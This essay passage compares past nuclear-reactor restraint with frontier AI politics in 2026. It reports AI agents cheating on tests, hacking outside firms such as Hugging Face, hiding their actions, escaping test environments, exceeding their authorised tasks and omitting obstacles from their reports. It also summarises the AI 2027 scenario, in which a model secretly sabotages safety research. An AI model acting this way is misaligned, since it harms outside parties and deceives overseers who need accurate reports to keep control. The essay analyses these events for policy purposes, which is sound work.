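| General Electric engineers, 1976 | California's legislature | New reactors in the state | 50 years so far |
| Tepco's records, 2002 | Safety agency and Tepco | All 17 of Tepco's reactors | Three weeks for all 17 at once, over two years for some |
| Korean parts, 2012 | Government and operator | Two reactors | About two months |
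| Korean cables, 2013 | Safety commission | Three reactors and the opening of a fourth | About seven months for the three |

In Japan and South Korea, regulators had the power to keep reactors off, and they used it because the evidence showed which machines had problems and what to do about them. Once workers had inspected the cracks or replaced the cables, nobody had a reason to keep the plants shut. California's halt has lasted much longer because it depends on a condition that the federal government has never met.

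### The OpenAI incident

In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lost control of some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Tidy's *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (2026), hundreds of agents worked together to cheat on tests, attacked the computers of several outside companies and tried to hide what they had done. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At about the same time, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring.

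The incident was a warning shot, an event that shows a danger through limited harm, rather than only a disclosure. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small. In that respect it resembled Three Mile Island, where the core melted but the containment held.

Experts drew very different conclusions from the incident. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write an independent report on it, thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not sure there would be another warning as clear before it was too late. Her estimate is an impression, since nobody knows what the rest of the way would consist of, but she had read tens of thousands of the agents' messages and reasoning records. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that the agents had gone against the spirit of the values they were taught, and he expected the risks to grow.

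The companies were slow to notice these incidents or slow to disclose them. Tidy writes that agents at both firms were out of control for months before anyone realised. Lovely (2026), in *We have started losing control of AI*, describes a separate group of OpenAI agents that took over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. Records from the site indicate that OpenAI employees found the group in June, but the public learned of it only from a Reuters report in September. Lovely, who wants frontier development shut down, calls this a cover-up, but the delay alone does not establish why the company kept quiet.

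OpenAI still released GPT-6 on 3 September, about a week after the independent report appeared. Lovely notes that the company's own safety researchers had warned that the new model was harder to monitor.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He also wrote that some of the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

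Coxon's resignation resembles those of the General Electric engineers, but his evidence was different. Bridenbaugh could point to a particular structure and say which plants had it. Coxon mainly charged that competition had made two companies careless, which an outsider cannot check by inspecting a part. His best support came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

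Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not the result of a calculation like the NRC's figure for core melts. It is still strong evidence of what well-informed insiders believe. Senior staff at nuclear manufacturers seldom said publicly that a product they continued to make might kill everyone.

Some critics think that companies exaggerate such fears for profit. Muldowney (2026), in *AI apocalypse now?*, describes the suspicion that AI companies ask for regulation because they can shape it to keep out smaller rivals, and the suspicion that they advertise a danger to sell protection against it. She also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, including AI's use in war and its effect on the climate.

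Either motive could explain a chief executive's statement better than it explains a resignation. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and it didn't obviously help his former employer, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Muldowney's point about motive also doesn't cast doubt on the OpenAI incident, because outside investigators examined the records and other companies suffered the attacks.

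### Dario Amodei's call to slow down

Four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that this development could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The other was that, in his view, the OpenAI incident would have been catastrophic if the agents had been equally disobedient but more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

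Amodei did not ask anyone to stop. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
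3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first step makes the others possible, because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it. The second is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rival firms to agree on how fast they will improve their products. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

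Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown earlier. In March 2023 thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading company paused. Amodei thought a pause made little sense then because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from such weak ones. He argued that even an extra year or two spent studying current models could now greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits his company, which spent the intervening years catching up with the leader.

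Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said the same day that they agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, describes the three men as calling for a global slowdown, which overstates their agreement. Only Anthropic had promised to do anything by itself, and it had promised to give evaluators access, not to slow down.

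By September 2026 the heads of three of the leading American AI companies had publicly accepted that their industry was moving too fast. No reactor manufacturer had responded to a disclosure in this way. General Electric defended its containments in 1976, and Tepco hid cracks in its reactors until the regulator exposed them.

### Trump's refusal

President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said the government could introduce some guardrails but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who, he said, were talking about things that would not happen. Superville and Tang (2026) note in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that people who had helped create the industry had raised the same concerns.

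A day later, Trump went further and called himself the only guardrail AI needed, according to The Irish Times' *Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026).

His adviser David Sacks made a better argument, which the Russian state outlet RT quotes in *Trump rejects AI giants’ warnings of existential threat* (2026). Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting to suspend competition law so that they could form a cartel. If their unreleased models frightened them, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right that nothing prevented either company from delaying its own models. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and the frontier would then advance at nearly the same speed. Amodei's second step was meant to solve that problem, which Sacks's answer leaves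 unsolved.

The White House did act on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding", which means it carries no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as making self-regulation the government's official response. That fits the vice president's remark, reported by Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The text does mention future "laws or regulations". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

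Trump was less consistent about China than his remarks in Ireland suggest. He hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House in late September, and the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he was rejecting such calls by 2 October. A hotline helps each side learn quickly about an accident and avoid mistaking it for an attack, but it does not require either side to slow its AI development.

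### What the companies did

OpenAI went further than the accord required in one case. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's head of safety said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

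This was restraint in the strict sense, since OpenAI had a product ready to sell and held it back because of its dangers. The company also gave something up, which counts against the view that the warnings were only publicity. However, the gap lasted only about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests it was more likely to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Much as with the Korean cable replacements, the product stayed out of use until its makers had a version that passed.

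Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after its chief executive had called for a slower pace in an essay. They are the same model with different safeguards, and the company restricts Mythos to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. The release is consistent with the essay, which said that pacing would not mean halting progress, but it also shows that calling for pacing commits a company to very little. An outsider could not tell from the release dates whether Anthropic had slowed down, because nobody knows when the models would otherwise have appeared.

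That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he called a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason is close to Trump's. Neither man proposed giving up the United States' lead, but they disagreed about how much care the country could take while keeping it.

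Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weaker evidence of belief than Hubinger's reply. The warning did not deter investors, and Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest share offering on record, according to the Associated Press.

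### Bills in Congress

The most restrictive proposal came before Coxon resigned. At the start of September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause frontier AI development in the United States until the country had a cabinet-level regulator and safety rules. The bill would also criminalize attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sanders cited Coxon's warning in support of the bill. Lovely considers it the best of the proposals, though he objects that it would still allow AI able to do nearly all human work.

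Anthropic had been circulating a milder draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. It would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and model evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

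In his November essay, Amodei outlined five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. The last two go well beyond the leaked draft. A court that must wait for proof of imminent catastrophe could hardly enforce a speed limit, because the limit is meant to apply before such proof exists.

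None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. California's legislators acted faster in 1976, when they knew that voters might impose something stricter within days. Congress faced no similar pressure in 2026, because the United States has no national referendums.

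### Public opinion

Americans were wary of AI long before September 2026. In 2021, 37 per cent told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That share was 38 per cent in 2022 and rose to 52 per cent in 2023. It was still 50 per cent in 2025, when 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

The jump came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The open letter asking for a pause and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by many leading researchers also appeared in that period, so the poll does not show how much of the jump was due to the warnings and how much to the product. Opinion moved by 14 points in a year without an accident and then stayed there, whereas about half of the initial shift after Three Mile Island faded within nine months.

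Most people already wanted rules before the latest warnings. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed. The question covered data security, which worries many people who have never thought about losing control of AI, so the result probably overstates support for slowing frontier AI development.

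The effect of the September events on these views is uncertain. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, but those people may not have believed them, and many live outside the United States. Polls from the first few weeks would also be a poor guide to lasting change, as the Harris series on nuclear plants showed in 1979. Support for rules had little room to grow, because four in five people already favoured them. A warning could still have made the issue more important to people who already agreed, but questions about support do not measure that.

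### Votes against data centres

Ballot measures gave voters a direct way to restrict data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, places in ten states voted on 41 such measures. The industry lost nearly all of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

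Opponents talked mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Two months earlier, Superville and Tang had found people in both parties making the same complaints and also objecting to the loss of farmland. The objections did not mention AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, and making AI perfectly safe would not reduce the water a data centre uses.

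The opposition was also well under way before the autumn. Muldowney reports that local resistance delayed or blocked at least 45 data-centre projects between April and June. She puts the cost to the industry at $68 billion, but that is probably the planned value of the projects rather than a loss, since a company can finish a delayed project later or build it elsewhere. She welcomes the backlash and accuses those who predict an AI apocalypse of wanting to keep people too afraid to organise.

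Some voters may have used the measures to express a wider dislike of AI because the ballot gave them no other way to do it. The results don't show how many did this and how many only wanted cheaper electricity, so it would be a mistake to count the votes as a response to Coxon or to the OpenAI incident. A closer precedent than Proposition 15 is the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, which delayed reactors for environmental reasons that had little to do with accidents.

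## Which conditions a frontier AI disclosure would share

Voters and councils can already delay data centres, but that does not keep a dangerous model out of use. Whether disclosing evidence about such a model could lead to lasting restraint depends on how far the disclosure would meet the seven conditions from the nuclear cases. A disclosure in December 2026 would not fully meet any of them. The two that best predicted lasting restraint, support from a political party and steps that are hard to undo, are both missing.

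| Condition | Nuclear cases | Frontier AI in 2026 | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible event with a clear cause | Hastened decisions but did not preserve them | Incidents are public, but most of the evidence is in company records | Partly |
| Party ally | Restraint held in both countries that had a strong one | Critics in both parties, but neither party is committed | No |
| Veto points | Slowed both construction and restarts | Many for data centres, few for models | Partly |
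| Slow, costly and fixed | True everywhere | True of data centres but not of models | Partly |
| Substitutes | Poor predictor | Older models can replace newer ones, but nothing replaces AI | Partly |
| Little gain for rivals | True almost everywhere | Companies and governments fear losing their lead | No |
| Hard to undo | Best predictor | A company can resume a halted project | No |

### Incidents without visible damage

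The Fukushima accident emptied whole towns, whereas a leaked memo about an AI system changes nothing people can see, and even a real break-in leaves few traces outside company records. But the amount of damage an AI incident causes has been a poor predictor of whether it gets attention.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on the blog Digital Spirits, compares the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models with earlier incidents. In one of them, between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. Politicians in Washington hardly reacted. OpenAI's models took much less from Hugging Face, yet within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, the leaders of a congressional subcommittee summoned Sam Altman to a briefing and 15 Republican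 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

The essay suggests that the Hugging Face attack made a better story and that people listened because the AI companies themselves said it mattered. Slovic's research on dread offers another explanation. Nobody directed the Hugging Face attack, unlike the one in Mexico, which a person directed, and lack of control is part of what makes a risk frightening. But lack of control cannot be the whole explanation, because few people noticed when Anthropic reported in April, deep in a 244-page document, that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages.

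The cause of an AI incident is harder to establish than the cause of a reactor fault. Inspectors could look at the cracks in Tepco's reactors. OpenAI apparently did not know that its models had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face described the break-in about a week later, according to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told CNAS's readers that there may be many more cases, because companies are under pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, but incidents inside their own systems can stay hidden.

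Companies sometimes volunteer information. Saunders points out in *AIPolitics 25* that OpenAI published a list of earlier failures that nobody had asked about the day before it admitted the Hugging Face attack. In one, a model found a way out of its test environment in about an hour. Saunders gives the company more credit for publishing the list than for the admission, which came after Hugging Face had gone to the police.

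A disclosure can also work as an advertisement. Lawfare uses historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims. News that a model can break into another company's systems alarms some people but impresses others, including investors, whereas news of cracks in a reactor never attracted buyers.

### Critics in both parties

AI restraint has supporters on both sides of American politics. On the left, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to pause frontier development. The 15 attorneys general are Republicans, as is Nathaniel Moran, who introduced a bill in June 2026 to make companies report serious AI incidents. Conley (2026) reports in *‘Hit the Brakes’* that after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, progressive politicians agreed that the danger was real but wanted Congress rather than technology billionaires to lead the response.

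But neither major American party has committed itself to restraint. Germany's Social Democrats would have lost voters to the Greens if they had returned to supporting nuclear power. American elections give small parties little chance of taking seats from large ones, so neither large party faces that threat. Concern in both parties could protect restraint if both made restraint their policy, as Austria's large parties did. Without such a commitment, neither has much reason to defend restraint when it becomes expensive.

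AI employees are a stronger source of opposition to their industry than nuclear employees were. Three engineers resigned from General Electric in 1976. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But four days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations had called for wider use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. More than 270 had signed by 3 August (Scott, 2026, *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*).

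Opponents of nuclear power also had allies who stood to profit, such as coal miners' unions and fossil fuel companies. No similarly wealthy industry would obviously gain from a halt to frontier AI.

### Permits for buildings but not for models

American opponents of nuclear power could do the most harm to a reactor project when the reactor was built but not yet licensed to run. The nearest equivalent for AI is when a company has trained a model and wants to use or sell it. Few authorities can stop the company then. CNAS reports that nobody in the US government oversees the capabilities of models that companies use only internally. In early 2026, those models were about two months ahead of the ones on sale.

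Officials have somewhat more influence over releases. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Altman was in Washington to press for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). His trip suggests the government could affect the timing, but that influence is far weaker than the power that kept the Shoreham plant shut. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk, though only from the European market.

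Data centres are more like reactors because they are expensive, cannot be moved, and need land, power and local permits. CNAS cites projections that leading American companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. However, blocking new data centres would restrain AI less than blocking new reactors restrained nuclear power. Existing reactors limit how much nuclear electricity a country can generate, but a company can still train better models in its existing data centres as its methods improve.

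AI companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months, so a one-month delay can use up much of a model's time as the company's best product. That hurts the company, but a successor soon replaces the delayed model, and opponents have to start again. Shoreham's owner, by contrast, had no second plant ready when it lost the first.

A trained model is also a file that people can copy. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. No American regulator could have recalled that model, even if it had been dangerous. Restraint is much easier before a model is published than afterwards. It is also easier at the frontier, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models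 and only a few make the chips needed to train them.

### Older models as substitutes

A country without reactors can burn gas or build wind farms, but nothing else offers the gains people expect from AI, so giving it up would mean losing far more. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that the United States could save about $16 billion a year by generating a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power instead of coal, if reactors were as cheap as they could be under better rules. The $700 billion that companies are spending on AI infrastructure is more than 40 times as much. Although the first figure is a yearly saving and the second an investment, the gap gives an idea of how much harder investors would fight restraint on AI.

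Customers would lose less from a halt at the frontier, because they could keep using the previous model. OpenAI's customers could still use GPT-6 while the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Even a long slowdown might leave room for large gains. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that in the project's scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s. That forecast may be far too high, but it rests on the reasonable premise that a country can limit the newest systems and still benefit from the ones it has.

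### The fear of losing to a rival

Germany's neighbours gained very little when it closed its reactors, but many American politicians believe that slowing AI would give China a decisive advantage. In July 2025 the White House presented its AI Action Plan at a summit called "Winning the AI Race" (The Nation, 2025), and in September 2026 Donald Trump used the argument about China to reject a slowdown. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

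A country or company that pauses alone will fall behind if the pause outlasts its lead. If its closest rival is two months behind, a three-month pause leaves it a month behind that rival. Competition at home can leave even less time to pause. At the start of 2026 several American companies seemed close to the lead, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, whose scenario puts two of them only a month behind the first.

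Countries have sometimes shown restraint despite intense rivalry. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But some of those states could rely on an ally's weapons. A company that falls behind in AI has no such protection, and a government might doubt any ally that offered it.

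A verified agreement could solve the problem, since nobody gains an advantage if everyone slows down. Nuclear phase-outs are no model for this, because countries did not need their rivals' consent to close reactors. The history of nuclear weapons is more relevant. Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it took more than a decade after 1945 to create the first international nuclear authority. States also adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones available. AI companies might release dozens of models during negotiations that long.

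### Halts that are easy to reverse

A halt to AI training is easier to reverse than the closure of a nuclear plant whose cooling towers have been demolished. A company that stops a training run can save the unfinished model, continue later from the same point, and use its computers for other work in the meantime. Even if it deleted the model, it would still have the data and methods to train it again.

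In *AI models are escaping their cages*, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, called for a "kill switch". A reliable switch would be valuable in an emergency, but whoever turned a system off could later turn it back on.

An idle reactor becomes harder to restart each year as its staff leave and its equipment ages, while a paused AI project may become easier to resume because chips and methods keep improving elsewhere. Publishing an AI model is also hard to undo, which makes later restraint harder.

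### The leaked memo in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagined a frontier AI disclosure more than a year before the real ones of 2026. In their scenario, an American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI system, Agent-4, for most of its research. Its safety team begins to suspect that Agent-4 is working against the company. When researchers add random noise to the system, it gets better at some safety research, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception surprisingly often, but the probes sometimes give false alarms.

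The safety team wants to go back to the previous model, Agent-3, until it knows more. OpenBrain's managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House creates a committee of officials and company managers, which has to decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4.

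The scenario then splits into two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the fault, Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own aims, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the second, public pressure and the members' own fears lead to a 6–4 vote to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They return to Agent-3 and then build a more transparent model, which speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

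The first ending resembles what happened after the General Electric resignations, when the regulator let the plants run. The quick fixes also resemble Tepco's rigged leak test, except that OpenBrain's managers believe their fixes work.

The second ending is closest to the South Korean cable scandal of 2013. The people in charge controlled particular machines, the evidence pointed to a particular fault, and the machines returned to service after workers replaced the faulty part. South Korea's reactors were off for about seven months, while OpenBrain has a safe model roughly as capable as Agent-4 after three months.

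Neither ending of *AI 2027* looks like Germany's phase-out. Even in the slowdown, Congress approves only payments for people who have lost their jobs. The president protects the American lead by closing rival projects and selling most of their computers to OpenBrain, which raises the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. In the web version, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that they prefer slowing down to racing but do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

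The scenario illustrates how little a disclosure settles when a small group can decide in private, though it is not evidence of how a real committee would vote, because both results are invented. The same memo leads to opposite outcomes if two of the ten members change their minds, and they could change them again a month later. With several companies close to the lead, a vote at one of them would settle even less.

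### Whether restraint needs a disaster

Some people in the industry think only a catastrophe would make governments act. According to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell said the head of one AI company had told him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case because it would lead to regulation. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* describes others who dread such an event because it could turn the public against AI.

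Austria rejected its reactor and California restricted new ones before any of the three accidents, which suggests that restraint does not require a disaster. Disasters also do not guarantee lasting restraint, since France continued with nuclear power after Chernobyl and Japan is restarting its plants.

A more hopeful argument is that politicians will act without a disaster once they understand that AI could kill them too, but fear for one's own life can lead to a race as easily as to restraint. Governments prepare in advance for invasions, which threaten leaders in a way that reactor accidents seldom do. They also grasped the danger of nuclear weapons very quickly, but the United States and the Soviet Union responded by building tens of thousands of them. In 2026, Trump did not accept that the danger from AI was real.

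Advocates of AI regulation have also drawn lessons from Three Mile Island. They note that a film had prepared the public for the accident, that distrust of the utility increased fear, and that campaigns did better with allies. They conclude that supporters of regulation should build coalitions and have proposals ready before a warning shot. That advice fits California in 1976, where legislators had bills ready when voters were about to decide. Three Mile Island itself is a less encouraging model, because the accident did not cause the collapse in orders and much of its effect on opinion soon faded.

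AI Impacts concludes more broadly from several countries that political decisions can keep a valuable technology out of use, so technological development is not inevitable. The German and Italian cases support this. The American case is weaker evidence, because AI Impacts attributes the end of reactor construction there mainly to regulation rather than weak demand.

Maas makes a similar case with a much longer list of technologies, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and radioactive "death dust". Such projects are easy to forget because nobody completed or kept them, which makes restraint seem rarer than it is. But abandoning some of them was not restraint, because they were too expensive or unlikely to work.

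Maas doubts that the list is a reliable guide to AI. Several of the abandoned technologies took a long time to develop with no profitable products along the way, belonged to a single institution or were unpopular. AI had few of these features when he wrote in August 2022. It now differs even more from his examples because it earns money at every stage and has several powerful developers. But the public has become warier of AI, which makes it more like the unpopular ones.

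### Avoiding a backlash

The CNAS commentary in Just Security that cites the "72 percent decline" treats restraint as the danger, warning that an AI disaster could bring heavy regulation and let China overtake the United States. To prevent this, it recommends light oversight, government testing and a central system for reporting incidents. These measures may be sensible, but the commentary supports them with a simplified history in which Fukushima caused the closure of all 17 German reactors, although most would probably have closed anyway.

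It also assumes that a backlash would do more harm than the technology. The evidence on deaths from coal supports that assumption for reactors, but the main dispute about frontier AI is whether stopping is more dangerous than continuing. After the Hugging Face attack, CNAS itself called for stronger measures, including mandatory incident reports and government evaluation of internal models.

Another proposal is for AI companies to police each other, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that the companies are "hostages of one another", much as Rees said of American utilities. But utilities had an incentive to keep each other careful, because an accident at one plant could close them all. In Bhardwaj's account, when one AI company is reckless, the others feel they have to follow.

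American utilities also had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they could share their safety methods without losing customers. Their inspectors had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. The White House accord of September 2026 has no comparable means of enforcement, an objection Steinbock (2026) raises in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a member of New York's Assembly makes the related point that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

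Even successful self-regulation would not amount to restraint. It helped American utilities get more electricity from their reactors, and an AI industry that copied their approach well might develop frontier models faster, because fewer incidents would interrupt the work.

### Whether the comparison fails altogether

Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists several objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. States controlled the riskiest nuclear technologies in the 1950s, while private companies lead AI development. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, and no comparable event has demonstrated a catastrophic risk from AI. She thinks history can offer lessons about governance but no blueprints.

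These objections apply mainly to nuclear weapons. Private companies built most American reactors, and Three Mile Island changed public opinion without killing anyone. Röhrlich also thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of the bombings persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

AI differs from reactors in exactly the respects that made nuclear restraint practical. This is a stronger objection to the comparison, but the comparison is still useful because it reveals those differences. Restraint on reactors often weakened even though they were slow to build and gave rivals little advantage. Restraint on AI should be harder to sustain, because AI is quick to copy and governments see it as a source of power. We can't estimate how much harder from the nuclear cases, since none of the countries involved faced those conditions.

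### What an effective disclosure would contain

A disclosure would be most likely to lead to restraint if it identified a specific fault that outsiders could check. Regulators in South Korea could tell from the altered test results which reactors to stop, whereas Jacob Coxon's warning did not identify anything specific for regulators to shut down.

A disclosure would also be more likely to lead to restraint if the fault affected every leading company, including those in China. Suppose outside evaluators found that a widely used training method made models secretly sabotage their successors, and published a test that any laboratory could repeat. The cause would be clear, and older models trained without the method could replace the faulty ones. Each government would have reason to distrust its own systems, so refusing to stop would look less like an advantage.

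Even this might not overcome rivalry. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4 but continues because it fears falling further behind. In the race ending, China's leader offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses because the United States is winning.

The disclosure would also have to reach someone with the power to act. California's legislators had that power in 1976, and they also had a deadline. Evaluators working inside an AI company could supply strong evidence, but those Anthropic has let in are there to check and report rather than to stop a model.

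The length of a halt would then depend on the condition for ending it. If a company only had to fix the fault, development would probably resume within weeks or months. California's ban has lasted 50 years because nobody has met its condition on nuclear waste. An AI law could similarly forbid models above a certain capability until independent experts agreed that developers could reliably make them act as intended. CNAS describes that as an unsolved scientific problem.

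Such a law could partly make up for the lack of anything to dismantle, but a legislature could still repeal it, and companies would have strong reasons to demand repeal. California's ban faced much less pressure because American utilities did not want to build reactors for most of those 50 years.
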